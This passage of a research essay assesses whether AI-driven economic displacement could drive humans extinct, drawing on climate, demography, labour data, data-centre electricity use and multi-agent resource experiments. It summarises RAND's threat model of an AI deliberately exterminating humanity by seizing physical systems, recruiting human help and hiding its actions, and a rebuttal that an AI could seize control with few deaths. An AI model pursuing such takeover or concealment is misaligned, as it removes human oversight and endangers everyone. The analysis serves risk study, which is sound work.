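Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, are more optimistic. They estimate that AI could avoid 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes of emissions a year by 2035 through better electricity systems, cheaper substitutes for meat and dairy, and faster adoption of electric cars. They expect data centres to add 0.4–1.6 billion tonnes. Both studies compare emissions that are very likely with savings that depend on companies and governments using the technology well. They also leave out most of AI's possible effect on the size of the economy.

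Growth could easily matter more than either figure. According to research that Kemp and colleagues cite, a plausible increase in economic growth could make the highest-emissions scenario 35% more likely, and that increase is modest compared with an industrial explosion. If the boom Binder describes raised energy use to 24 times today's level, and only a tenth of that energy came from fossil fuels, the economy would still burn nearly three times as much fossil fuel as people do now. The IPCC estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C of warming, so this would warm the planet by roughly 0.5°C per decade, not counting direct waste heat.

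Solar power is already cheap, and clean sources met all the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025, according to Climate Action Tracker. A machine economy might well build solar panels faster than coal mines. But owners competing with rivals would probably use whatever they could build soonest. The high-emissions scenarios that Burgess and colleagues reject therefore deserve more weight if such a boom is likely.

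### Would machines need a climate fit for people?

Machines need working power grids, ports and cooling systems, so floods and storms threaten them too. A company that protects its data centre by strengthening the local grid also helps the people who live nearby. Some critics of growth hope shortages will stop the machines before they do much harm. *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, an opinion piece by Rollo, mentions a writer who expects limited resources to halt the merging of people with machines. One reader doubted shortages would help, because technology companies would have first claim on whatever energy was left.

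Gradual warming would do much less harm to machines than to people. A typical solar panel loses 0.3–0.4% of its output for each degree Celsius of warming, so 4°C would reduce a machine economy's solar power by less than 2%. The same warming could reduce the food available per person by about 17%. Computer chips routinely run at 60°C or more, and their cooling systems can use water far too hot for a person to bathe in. Machines would also be unaffected if insects stopped pollinating crops. The machines' need for a stable climate would protect people against some sudden disasters, but hardly at all against failed harvests or humid heat.

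Chip factories also need extremely clean air, but they filter it indoors. A machine economy could tolerate a lot of soot, ozone or toxic dust outside, and in an extreme case even the very potent greenhouse gases discussed as a weapon in RAND's study of extinction.

People's need for clean air has been a powerful reason to reduce pollution. China cut the fine particles in its air by about 40% between 2013 and 2022, after public anger about smog in cities where its leaders also lived. Human owners of a machine economy would have the same reason to act if they lived among everyone else, but much less if they could move somewhere cleaner.

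## What it takes for a population to reach zero

Failed harvests, humid heat and lost wages could together kill billions of people. For humans to go extinct, the people who are hardest to reach would also have to die. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

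Even death rates that sound total leave a lot of people, because 8.2 billion is such a large number to start from.

| Share of people who die | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 billion |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

The Black Death may have killed half of Europe's people in the 14th century, but the population recovered within about two hundred years. A worldwide disaster of that severity would reach only the first row. Each further row is harder to reach, because the people who depend most on shops, ports and power stations would probably die first. If trade stopped, a family in Cairo that eats bread made from imported wheat could go hungry within weeks, while a family in the New Guinea highlands that grows its own sweet potatoes could still feed itself.

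### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon work at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate). They asked only whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as success.

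Vermeer summarises the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, because people are too numerous and too spread out. Some people would also survive ordinary global warming, since they could move as far as the poles. Engineered pandemics are a plausible extinction threat, but the AI would also have to reach communities that cut themselves off. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The other threat is the deliberate release of greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, which could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

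Vermeer concludes that any of this would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident, but that it is "not absurd" to think AI could kill everyone. This conclusion does not fully support the original hypothesis.

RAND has listed what an AI would need to exterminate humanity deliberately, though it did not study slow economic displacement. The AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the key physical systems, get people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. A machine economy that had displaced everyone would lack the goal, but it would already run the physical systems and maintain itself without people. It would hardly need their help, and it would have little reason to hide anything from people who couldn't stop it.

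Whether machines intend to cause extinction matters most when few people are left. An AI trying to kill everyone would search for the last survivors, while a machine economy without that aim would kill them only if it happened to take or ruin something they need.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because conquerors rarely need to kill a whole population. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed around 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. The organisation argued that an AI could take control with similarly few deaths and then, if its goal was extinction, bring it about by any method and over any length of time. It also objected that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND had considered. One reader answered that critics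 should then name a method RAND had missed.

The point about time is strong, and it applies to displacement as well as to attack. A remote village can wait out an epidemic for a few years, but not the permanent loss of its land. A population of a million that shrinks by 3% a year falls to 1,000 after about 230 years, and this requires no dramatic action in any single year.

The Dutch example supports the argument less well. The Netherlands had more inhabitants at the end of the occupation than at the beginning, yet the occupiers and their collaborators murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. The occupiers had the same control over everyone, and who died depended largely on whom they meant to kill. Permanent control by machines would make extinction possible, but extinction would still require either a motive to kill everyone or an industrial side effect that reached everyone.

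### How few people are enough

Biologists use the term minimum viable population for the smallest group with a good chance of lasting for a given time, such as a 99% chance over 40 generations. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed a rule of thumb, still in use, that a population needs about 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run and about 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long run. The total population has to be several times larger, because some individuals are too old or too young to breed and others never do.

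A small group can die out from genetic problems, but also from a bad winter, an epidemic, or a generation in which most of the children happen to be boys. In 2007, Lochran Traill and colleagues combined estimates of the minimum viable population, the smallest population likely to survive long term, for 212 species and found a median of about 4,200 individuals. These estimates were not made for humans, who can store food, plan marriages and warn each other of danger.

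The estimates for humans mostly come from people designing starships, and they differ widely. The anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended a crew of at least 14,000 for a voyage of 150 years, with a wide margin for disasters. The astrophysicist Frédéric Marin and a colleague calculated that 98 people could be enough for a voyage of 6,300 years if everyone followed strict rules about whom to have children with. Survivors of a catastrophe wouldn't have a ship's supplies or anyone to enforce such rules.

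Some small, isolated populations have survived, and others have disappeared. In 1790, fewer than 30 people, mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* and the Tahitians with them, landed on Pitcairn in the South Pacific. Most of the men soon killed each other, but by 1856 the island had almost 200 inhabitants. Polynesians had lived on Pitcairn centuries earlier but were gone when the mutineers arrived. Archaeologists suspect that their community failed after trade with the larger island of Mangareva stopped. The Norse settlements in Greenland had perhaps 2,000 people and lasted more than four centuries before they disappeared, although some people may have left.

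So Vermeer's few thousand is a reasonable guess, but it's far from a guarantee. The calculations below use a more cautious threshold of 10,000. The survivors would also have to be able to find each other. If 8,200 people were scattered evenly over the world's land outside Antarctica, each would be alone in an area about half the size of Belgium.

### People who buy and sell very little

The world has around 500 million farms smaller than two hectares, and perhaps two billion people live on them. They work about an eighth of the world's farmland but grow roughly a third of its food. Most buy fertiliser, tools and medicine, and many buy part of their food, so a collapse in trade or a jump in prices would kill some of them. But if even one in 10,000 survived, 200,000 people would still be alive.

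Some peoples have no contact with the world economy, so they have no wages to lose. In 2025 the campaign group Survival International counted 196 uncontacted groups, most of them in the Amazon. It warned that half of them could still be wiped out within ten years, mainly because loggers, miners and others are moving onto their land. Living outside the economy therefore protects people only while nobody in it wants their land or resources.

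Displacement would have to reach these people where they live to kill them too, most obviously by taking their land. Businesses usually take the best sites first, and for machines those would be sunny, flat, rich in minerals or close to a port. Land that no business uses earns no rent, so as long as some of it can grow food, people can live there without outbidding anybody. Extinction would require machines to use even cloudy valleys, steep hillsides and small islands, or to clear them for some other reason.

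Machines might not need all of the world's habitable land for centuries, if ever, but fast growth could also bring that about quite suddenly. If machines occupied 1% of the land and the area they needed doubled every year, they would need all of it in less than seven years. People in the mountains would see very little change for most of that time.

Governments can keep outsiders away from isolated people. India, for example, forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants attack visitors. Such protection works only if the state enforces it, and colonial Newfoundland failed to do so for the Beothuk. Protection wouldn't necessarily be worse in a machine economy, because a small reserve costs very little and a government with machines that obey it could guard one better than any colonial governor could.

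Pollution can reach people who trade with nobody. In the 1980s, researchers found high levels of industrial chemicals in the breast milk of Inuit women in northern Quebec, far from the factories that had made or used them. The chemicals had travelled north through air and water and built up in the animals the women ate. The levels were a serious health concern but nowhere near high enough to wipe out a community, and most pollutants become much more dilute with distance. To kill off remote communities this way, a machine economy would have to release far more pollution and keep releasing it.

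A changed atmosphere is the most dangerous possibility because nobody can move away from it. Heat from an enormous industry, or the gases that RAND considered, could in principle make the whole surface uninhabitable. Vermeer's claim that this could not happen by accident fits a world where people run the factories and monitor the air, but it is less convincing if nobody who needs the air has any say over the factories. Running out of oxygen is much less likely. Oxygen's share of the air is falling by only about 0.002% a year, mostly because people burn fossil fuels, and those fuels would run out long before breathing became difficult.

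The chance of extinction depends heavily on whether the survivors all face the same danger. Suppose there are 200 isolated communities, and each has a 95% chance of dying out for its own local reasons, such as a mine in one valley and a dam in the next. The chance that all of them die out is about 1 in 30,000. If they all face the same lethal heat instead, that chance could be close to 95%. A worldwide change in the climate or the air therefore matters far more for extinction than unemployment, land prices or hunger, even though those might kill more people.

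### Too few births

A population disappears if people have too few children for long enough, even if nobody dies early. As Korinek and Stiglitz note, this could happen without starvation, because parents who can feed a child may still be unable to afford the space, education and prospects they want for one.

Replacement fertility, the number of births per woman that keeps a population constant over the long run, is about 2.1. It is slightly above two because a few more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. If women have *b* children on average, each generation is *b*/2.1 times as large as the one before. With 30 years to a generation, the time it takes to fall from 8.2 billion people to 10,000 is:

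years = 30 × ln(8.2 billion / 10,000) / ln(2.1 / b)

| Births per woman | Size of each generation compared with the last | Years until 10,000 people are left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 33% | 370 |
| 1.0 | 48% | 550 |
| 1.2 | 57% | 730 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 1,200 |
| 1.8 | 86% | 2,650 |

The birth rate in the top row is close to South Korea's record low in 2023, so such rates are possible for a whole country, at least for a while. But the formula overstates the speed of the decline because it applies the low rate to everyone at once. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) follows each age group separately in 236 countries and territories. It uses the United Nations' projections until 2100, then assumes that every country gradually moves to the same birth rate and that life expectancy rises to 100. At 1.2 births per woman, the average in East Asia today, the world still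 has a billion people in 2340. After that, the population halves about every 40 years. If that continued, it would reach 10,000 around the year 3000, about 250 years later than in the table.

Spears and colleagues warn that their method was not meant for very small populations and that nobody can predict what people would do in one. In their model, if the world starts returning to replacement fertility in 2125, the population settles at around 8 billion. If it starts in 2175 after a period of very low fertility, the population may settle at only 2 to 4 billion. A delay can therefore leave the population permanently smaller by billions, but a recovery at almost any point in the next several centuries prevents extinction.

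### Would low fertility last?

Women now have 2.25 children on average, down from 3.31 in 1990, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. In the same report, the UN projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*.

Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think that humanity probably fell below replacement fertility for the first time in 2026. They put the worldwide replacement level at 2.20 children per woman, because more children die young in poor countries, and expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026).

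Births in a single year can mislead because they drop when women postpone having children and recover when the postponed children are born. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, therefore look at how many children women have over their lifetimes. Spears and colleagues count 27 countries where this number has fallen below 1.9, and it has not returned to 2 in any of them. Government incentives can change the timing of births considerably but seem to have little effect on the lifetime total.

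This is good evidence that low fertility can last for several decades, but much weaker evidence that it can last for 550 years, which is longer than the time since Columbus reached America. Most of the world has had reliable contraception for only two or three generations.

It's also unclear whether displacement would lower births or raise them. Poverty alone doesn't seem to prevent large families. Women in Chad, one of the world's poorest countries, have 6.0 children on average, according to PRB's *Beyond the Headlines*. Korinek and Stiglitz's argument is about people who expect a certain standard of living and then can't provide it, which describes Seoul better than rural Chad. But Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that births have recently fallen most outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and schooling, so the argument may come to apply more widely.

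Some of the usual explanations for small families involve work. Women delay having children to study and build careers, and parents have fewer children so that they can spend more on each one's education. If jobs disappeared but people had a decent income from elsewhere, both reasons would matter much less. AI could also make raising children easier, or make life without children more entertaining. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick say AI could overturn their forecast but don't predict in which direction.

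In most shrinking populations, land and housing eventually become cheaper, which might persuade some couples to have another child. That would not happen if machines took over the land people gave up. But cheaper housing may not raise births much, since Japan has millions of empty homes and very few births. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick argue that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back up to 2.1 children per woman.

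### Groups that keep having children

A population that averages one child per woman can include a group that averages six. If the children in that group grow up to have large families too, the group makes up more of each generation, and eventually the total population starts to rise. Galiani and Sosa's *Composition Beats Collapse* (2025) models how parents pass on family size along with religion and other group identities. Using data for the United States and the world, they find that groups with many children and few people leaving become a larger share of the population until the whole population grows. They consider extinction unlikely even if every country is below replacement fertility.

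The Amish, a Christian group in North America that avoids much modern technology, are the best-known example. They have about six children per family, roughly 85% of whom stay in the church. Their numbers have grown from around 5,000 in 1900 to 400,000 today, doubling every 20 years. At that rate, they would outnumber today's world population in less than 300 years. Farmland would run out long before then, but the calculation shows how quickly one fast-growing group could reverse a worldwide decline.

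A group's growth depends on how many children it has and how many of them stay. Without converts, it grows only if births per woman times the share of children who stay and have families of the same size is above 2.1. To avoid shrinking, a group must keep 35% of its children if women have six births each, and 70% if they have three. A group with three births per woman that kept only 60% would shrink, even though its families were well above replacement size.

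Groups that now have large families may also start having fewer children. Spears and colleagues cite research showing that fertility is falling in essentially every population and subpopulation, including 16 sections of Indian society. If even the groups with the most children drop below 2.1 per woman, their growing share of the population won't stop the total from shrinking. Galiani and Sosa's simulation covers ten generations, or about 300 years, and few religious communities have kept the same habits for that long.

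The objection is still very strong when applied to extinction. Fertility would have to stay below replacement everywhere for many centuries, because any group that stayed above it could keep growing. Demographers who expect a long decline could easily be right about the next 200 years but wrong about the next thousand.

Displacement could change this by taking away the means to raise large families. The Amish buy farmland for their children, and in parts of Pennsylvania it has become so expensive that many have taken up other trades or moved to states where land is cheaper. If machines bid up the price of land everywhere and nobody paid people for trades like carpentry, such communities could not afford to expand. They could then stay small or disappear, even if they wanted many children. Low fertility would therefore probably lead to extinction only if people also lost their land.

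### How long each route would take

| Route | How soon it could leave nobody |
|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | Possibly months or years, if it reached every isolated community |
| Extreme heating by industry | About 10 years into a boom with yearly doubling of energy use, or about 25 years at 30% growth |
| Loss of food and land | Billions of deaths within years, but decades or centuries for the last communities |
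| No births at all | About 120 years |
| 1.0 birth per woman | 550 years to reach 10,000 people, and longer to reach zero |

The heating times are based on the assumption that energy use keeps growing at full speed until disaster, so they are closer to a physical minimum than to a forecast.

Some forecasters expect everyone to be dead by 2050. Extinction that soon would probably require an attack or a drastic change to the planet. Falling births would be too slow, because more than 6 billion of the people alive today would still be living in 2050 even if no more children were born. Hunger alone is also an unlikely cause, since it would have to kill even subsistence farmers and uncontacted peoples within 24 years.

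Hunger and falling births could together drive humans extinct, though neither would be likely to do so alone. If a famine left 820,000 people and the survivors had one child per woman, their number would fall to 10,000 in about 180 years, instead of the 550 it would take without the famine. Survivors of past disasters have usually had plenty of children once they had land and food again, but survivors of this famine might not be able to if machines kept the land.

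## Measurements of the present economy and of AI agents

If machines began to displace people, the early steps would be lost work and competition with machines for energy and land. These should appear in ordinary statistics long before famine and centuries of low births, which would come at the end. Data from 2025 and 2026 contain some signs of lost work, mostly among young people in office jobs, and of strong competition for electricity in a few places.

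### Young people in office jobs

The most detailed employment data come from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, an estimate of how much of a job's work a language model could help with or take over. They found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs.

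Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose 10% in the less exposed ones. The exposed group is therefore 19% smaller than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as the other, though about half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Older workers show no comparable gap.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing the ones they had, and base pay did not adjust in the same way. This fits Edhan and Hellman's model, in which jobs can disappear while average pay holds steady.

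Some evidence suggests that AI is partly responsible. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where AI mostly helps people do their work. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim to have measured an effect of AI. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap.

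*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses public data to compare young and older workers in exposed industries and in others. On this comparison, young workers in exposed industries had fallen about 16% behind by the end of 2025. The same calculation gives similar figures for earlier recessions, 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for 2008–09. In a separate household survey, the recent figure is 12%, but it drops to about 2% when the data are averaged differently.

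So a weak job market can produce this pattern without AI. But in the earlier recessions, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, whereas this time their employment seems to have held up. Employers may have stopped hiring beginners because AI does beginners' work, or they may be protecting experienced staff in uncertain times.

Comparisons of firms that use AI with firms that don't have produced conflicting results about its effects on jobs and pay. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, using chatbots had changed average earnings and hours by less than 2%. Outcomes for young workers in exposed jobs had worsened in Denmark,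 as in America, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. By contrast, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites an American study in which junior employment fell relative to senior employment within firms that adopted AI, and another that found average gains in employment and wages in more exposed sectors.

The Danish result is the most carefully measured of these, but its records end in December 2024. Chatbots then mostly answered questions and drafted text, while the agents of late 2026 can finish whole projects. The best score on the Remote Labor Index roughly doubled in November 2026, after all the employment data described here. The Danish method would also miss any harm that equally affected firms that used AI and firms that didn't, for example if employers who didn't yet use AI stopped hiring because they expected to adopt it.

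Other statistics point to a slower job market for office workers. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found that, relative to other workers, people in jobs highly exposed to AI now find new jobs and switch employers less often than before. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, a shortfall of nearly 5%. The researchers who made that estimate say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of it. The rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs since April 2023.

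*The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (International Labour Organization, 2026) concludes that large-scale displacement remains limited, which still seems right for most countries.

### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for displacement because chatbots can do much of the work. Global call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). In the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

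That is a decline of about 2% a year, less than half the rate at which American working horses disappeared. Most people who leave find other work, but it is often worse. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of those who move end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only about one in nine moves into technical support, software or a similar field, where median pay is 7–13% higher.

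In the Philippines, by contrast, one of the main countries for this work, contact centres and related businesses added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025. That was a rise of 3.7%, to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

Both reports can be true, because the decline began in rich countries, and a company that closes a call centre in Ohio may move some of the work to Manila and use a chatbot for the rest. The Philippine total also covers more than call centres and stops at the end of 2025. The industry's trade association has an interest in reporting good news, but it has cut its best-case 2028 target for the wider outsourcing industry from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million.

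Even with growth in the Philippines, AI may have displaced some workers there. In one study, AI assistance helped customer support workers resolve 15% more problems per hour. A company with the same number of calls could manage with 13% fewer staff, and would need 15% more work to keep everyone. Philippine firms seem to have found enough customers so far, but they could lose them for reasons unrelated to AI, since American politicians are trying to bring call centre jobs back to the United States.

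### Labour's share of income

American workers received 52.8% of what businesses outside farming produced in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The share, which includes benefits such as health insurance, was 66.2% in late 1960, as Phillips (2026) shows in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. A different measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which this measure stays below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

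Kulveit and colleagues observe that labour's share has stayed at around 60% for over a century, which is therefore becoming out of date, at least on these measures. But most of the fall happened before AI could have caused it. Federal Reserve official Michael Barr says the fall began in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). GDN Online reports that the usual explanations include weaker trade unions, the move of well-paid factory jobs abroad and earlier kinds of automation.

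Labour's share can also fall because of how income is recorded. A dentist who owns her practice can take her earnings as a salary, which counts as labour income, or as profit, which may not. If many owners switch from salary to profit, labour's share falls although nobody's work or income has changed. *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from such changes. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks even the recent gains in productivity predate AI, according to *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026).

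Since 1960, labour's share of income has fallen by a fifth, while American output per person has more than tripled. Workers as a group have become much richer while receiving a smaller part of the total. This fits the pattern of relative disempowerment, though any loss of influence is harder to measure. If the share kept falling at its average pace since 2001, around 0.4 percentage points a year, it would take over a century to approach zero.

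A few quarters of 2026 look worse. Hourly pay after inflation fell by 3.1% in the second quarter although productivity rose, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), so workers were losing purchasing power as well as their share of income. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and higher prices can cut real pay without any automation, so it would take several more years of similar figures to suggest a new trend.

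### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.5% of the world total, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3%. The 2025 figure is an average of 55 gigawatts, about 0.3% of humanity's total energy use.

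Data centres' electricity consumption rose by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for all electricity, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. But data centres accounted for about 7% of the world's additional demand. Factories, household appliances and commercial buildings contributed more, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). If data centres' consumption kept growing by 17% a year, in about 27 years it would match the whole world's electricity use today.

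Greater efficiency hasn't stopped this growth. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently been falling at least tenfold each year, but that people use AI much more, and that generating video or running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. In Korinek's model, too, owners run more machines when machines get cheaper to run.

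Equipment shortages may slow the expansion more than fuel shortages. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and data centre developers who can't get a grid connection now want turbines of their own. They need to install 30–70% more capacity than a data centre uses to supply it reliably. A town that needs a new power station has to join the same queue for turbines.

Data centres use a much larger share of electricity in some places than the world average. In Ireland they took 22% of metered electricity in 2024, more than all the country's urban homes. In Virginia their share was about a quarter in 2023. The IEA projects that data centres will cause almost half of the growth in US electricity demand up to 2030. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's present peak demand, according to the engineers' institution IET. Developers will probably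 never build many of these, since they often apply for several sites and use only one.

Ireland is a test of whether machines always win when they compete with households for electricity. Its grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin several years ago because it feared blackouts. The companies could have outbid most households, but the operator didn't hold an auction.

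### Why bills rise in some places

Much of the cost of electricity is fixed. A power company has to pay for its lines and power stations however much it sells, so a new customer can raise or lower everyone's bills. Suppose a company has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours a year, which comes to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour before fuel. A data centre then asks for another 2 terawatt-hours a year.

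| What happens | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour for households |
|---|---|
| No data centre | 10.0 cents |
| The company has power to spare | 8.3 cents |
| It needs $400 million a year of new equipment, and all customers share the cost | 11.7 cents |
| The same, but the data centre uses only half of what it asked for | 12.7 cents |
| The data centre pays for the new equipment itself | 10.0 cents |

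The IEA gives the same reasons for the differences between places. Data centres tend to raise electricity prices where supply is tight, and they can lower them where power stations are partly idle. They also take less time to build than power lines, and their owners often reserve much more capacity than they use at first. Regulators decide who pays for the equipment left idle as a result.

American experience fits this fairly well. Between 2019 and 2024, states where electricity demand grew quickly tended to have smaller price rises than states where it shrank. PJM, the grid that serves about 65 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, then ran short of spare capacity. PJM pays power stations in advance to be available, and the price it pays rose about ninefold in a single auction. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost for 2025–26 to existing and expected data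 centres. If households paid in proportion to their electricity use, their share would be a little under $60 a person for the year.

AI data centres are a small but real example of machines outbidding people for energy, because higher electricity prices do little to discourage their operators. A large AI data centre that draws one gigawatt costs around $40 billion to build and equip, by common industry estimates, or nearly $7 billion a year if the equipment lasts six years. Its electricity costs about $500 million a year at $60 a megawatt-hour. Doubling the price of power would therefore raise the data centre's total costs by only about 7%, while doubling what a household pays for the same power.

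However, data centres are often not the main reason for a higher electricity bill. Gas prices, storm repairs, wildfire precautions and replacing old power lines have all raised bills in places with few data centres.

### Water, land and farming

The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* put the water consumption of the world's data centres at about 560 billion litres a year, including water used by the power stations and chip factories that supply them. Farms withdraw about 2,800 trillion litres a year from rivers, lakes and wells, about 5,000 times as much. Crops consume only part of that water, but still far more than data centres do.

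A single large user can still noticeably affect a local water supply. In 2021 Google's data centres consumed more than a quarter of the water supply of The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. In Newton County, Georgia, a couple told *The New York Times* in 2025 that their well had begun to fail after Meta started building a data centre next door. Meta denied responsibility, citing a groundwater study it had commissioned.

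Data centre buildings cover a negligible part of the world's land. Solar farms supplying all their electricity, at the 10 watts per square metre used earlier, would cover about 5,500 square kilometres, or 0.01% of the world's farmland. American farmers use well over 100,000 square kilometres to grow maize for ethanol, which was enough to affect world food prices noticeably. Data centres would therefore have to grow perhaps 20-fold, with all their solar panels on good cropland, to have a similar effect.

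Farmers can't match what data centre developers pay for land. Sites in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, have sold for more than $2 million an acre, several hundred times the average price of American cropland. But data centres need far too little land to matter to the food supply.

There is no good evidence so far that data centres have priced anyone out of food, but their effect on access to electricity is less certain. American utilities disconnect households for unpaid bills millions of times a year, as they did before the AI boom. An extra $60 per person probably pushes some families into debt or disconnection, but it would be hard to tell them apart from families who fell behind because of rent, illness or the price of gas. Some people may therefore already have lost electricity partly because of AI, in countries rich enough to prevent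 it at little cost.

### Groups of AI agents with a shared resource

If AI agents come to manage more of the economy, how they treat shared resources will matter. The best-known simulation of this, GovSim, tests whether groups of language models can avoid using up a common resource (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024, *Cooperate or Collapse*). In one version, the agents play villagers who fish in the same lake.

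The lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch, and the agents can talk to each other between catches. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes, but if fewer than 5 tonnes remain, the fishery collapses. Five agents can therefore catch 10 tonnes each every month forever, because the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tonnes, the stock after regrowth falls to 80, then to 40, and the third month's catch empties the lake.

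A group survives if its fishery lasts 12 months. The best model in 2024 managed this in fewer than 54% of runs, and most models did far worse. When agents could not talk to each other, they overused the resource by 22%. Piatti and colleagues suspected that the models failed to work out the long-term results of greedy choices. When they prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, the resource lasted four months longer on average.

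*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) confirmed that large models could cooperate with or without this hint, while smaller ones failed without it. Later experiments have mostly used GovSim to study other questions. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tests how well agents coordinate without the conversation or the hint. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines how relationships between agents affect their choices, using models such as GPT-4.1 and LLaMA 3.3. Those models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so the 54% figure is poor evidence of how current agents would behave.

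Agents can also fail by using too few of the resources available. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two services, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. An old report gave the larger service's capacity as zero, but a newer record showed it completing a job. If all nine agents sensibly concluded that the larger service was working and chose it, they completed six jobs instead of the possible eight because the smaller service was left idle. The agents all made the same choice because they were identical and couldn't see what the others chose.

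*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used newer models and more realistic tasks to compare one agent serving everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent. In one test, up to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers had to get their corrections into a shared program before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a clinic that was already full. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best possible outcome, except for the clinic, where it gives the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs altogether.

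| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers' queue | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% |

The agents in this table could talk to each other. In the computing test, agents that couldn't talk reached only 7%. But at the clinic, Claude Opus 5's teams did better without messages, possibly because all the agents could already read the same patient notes.

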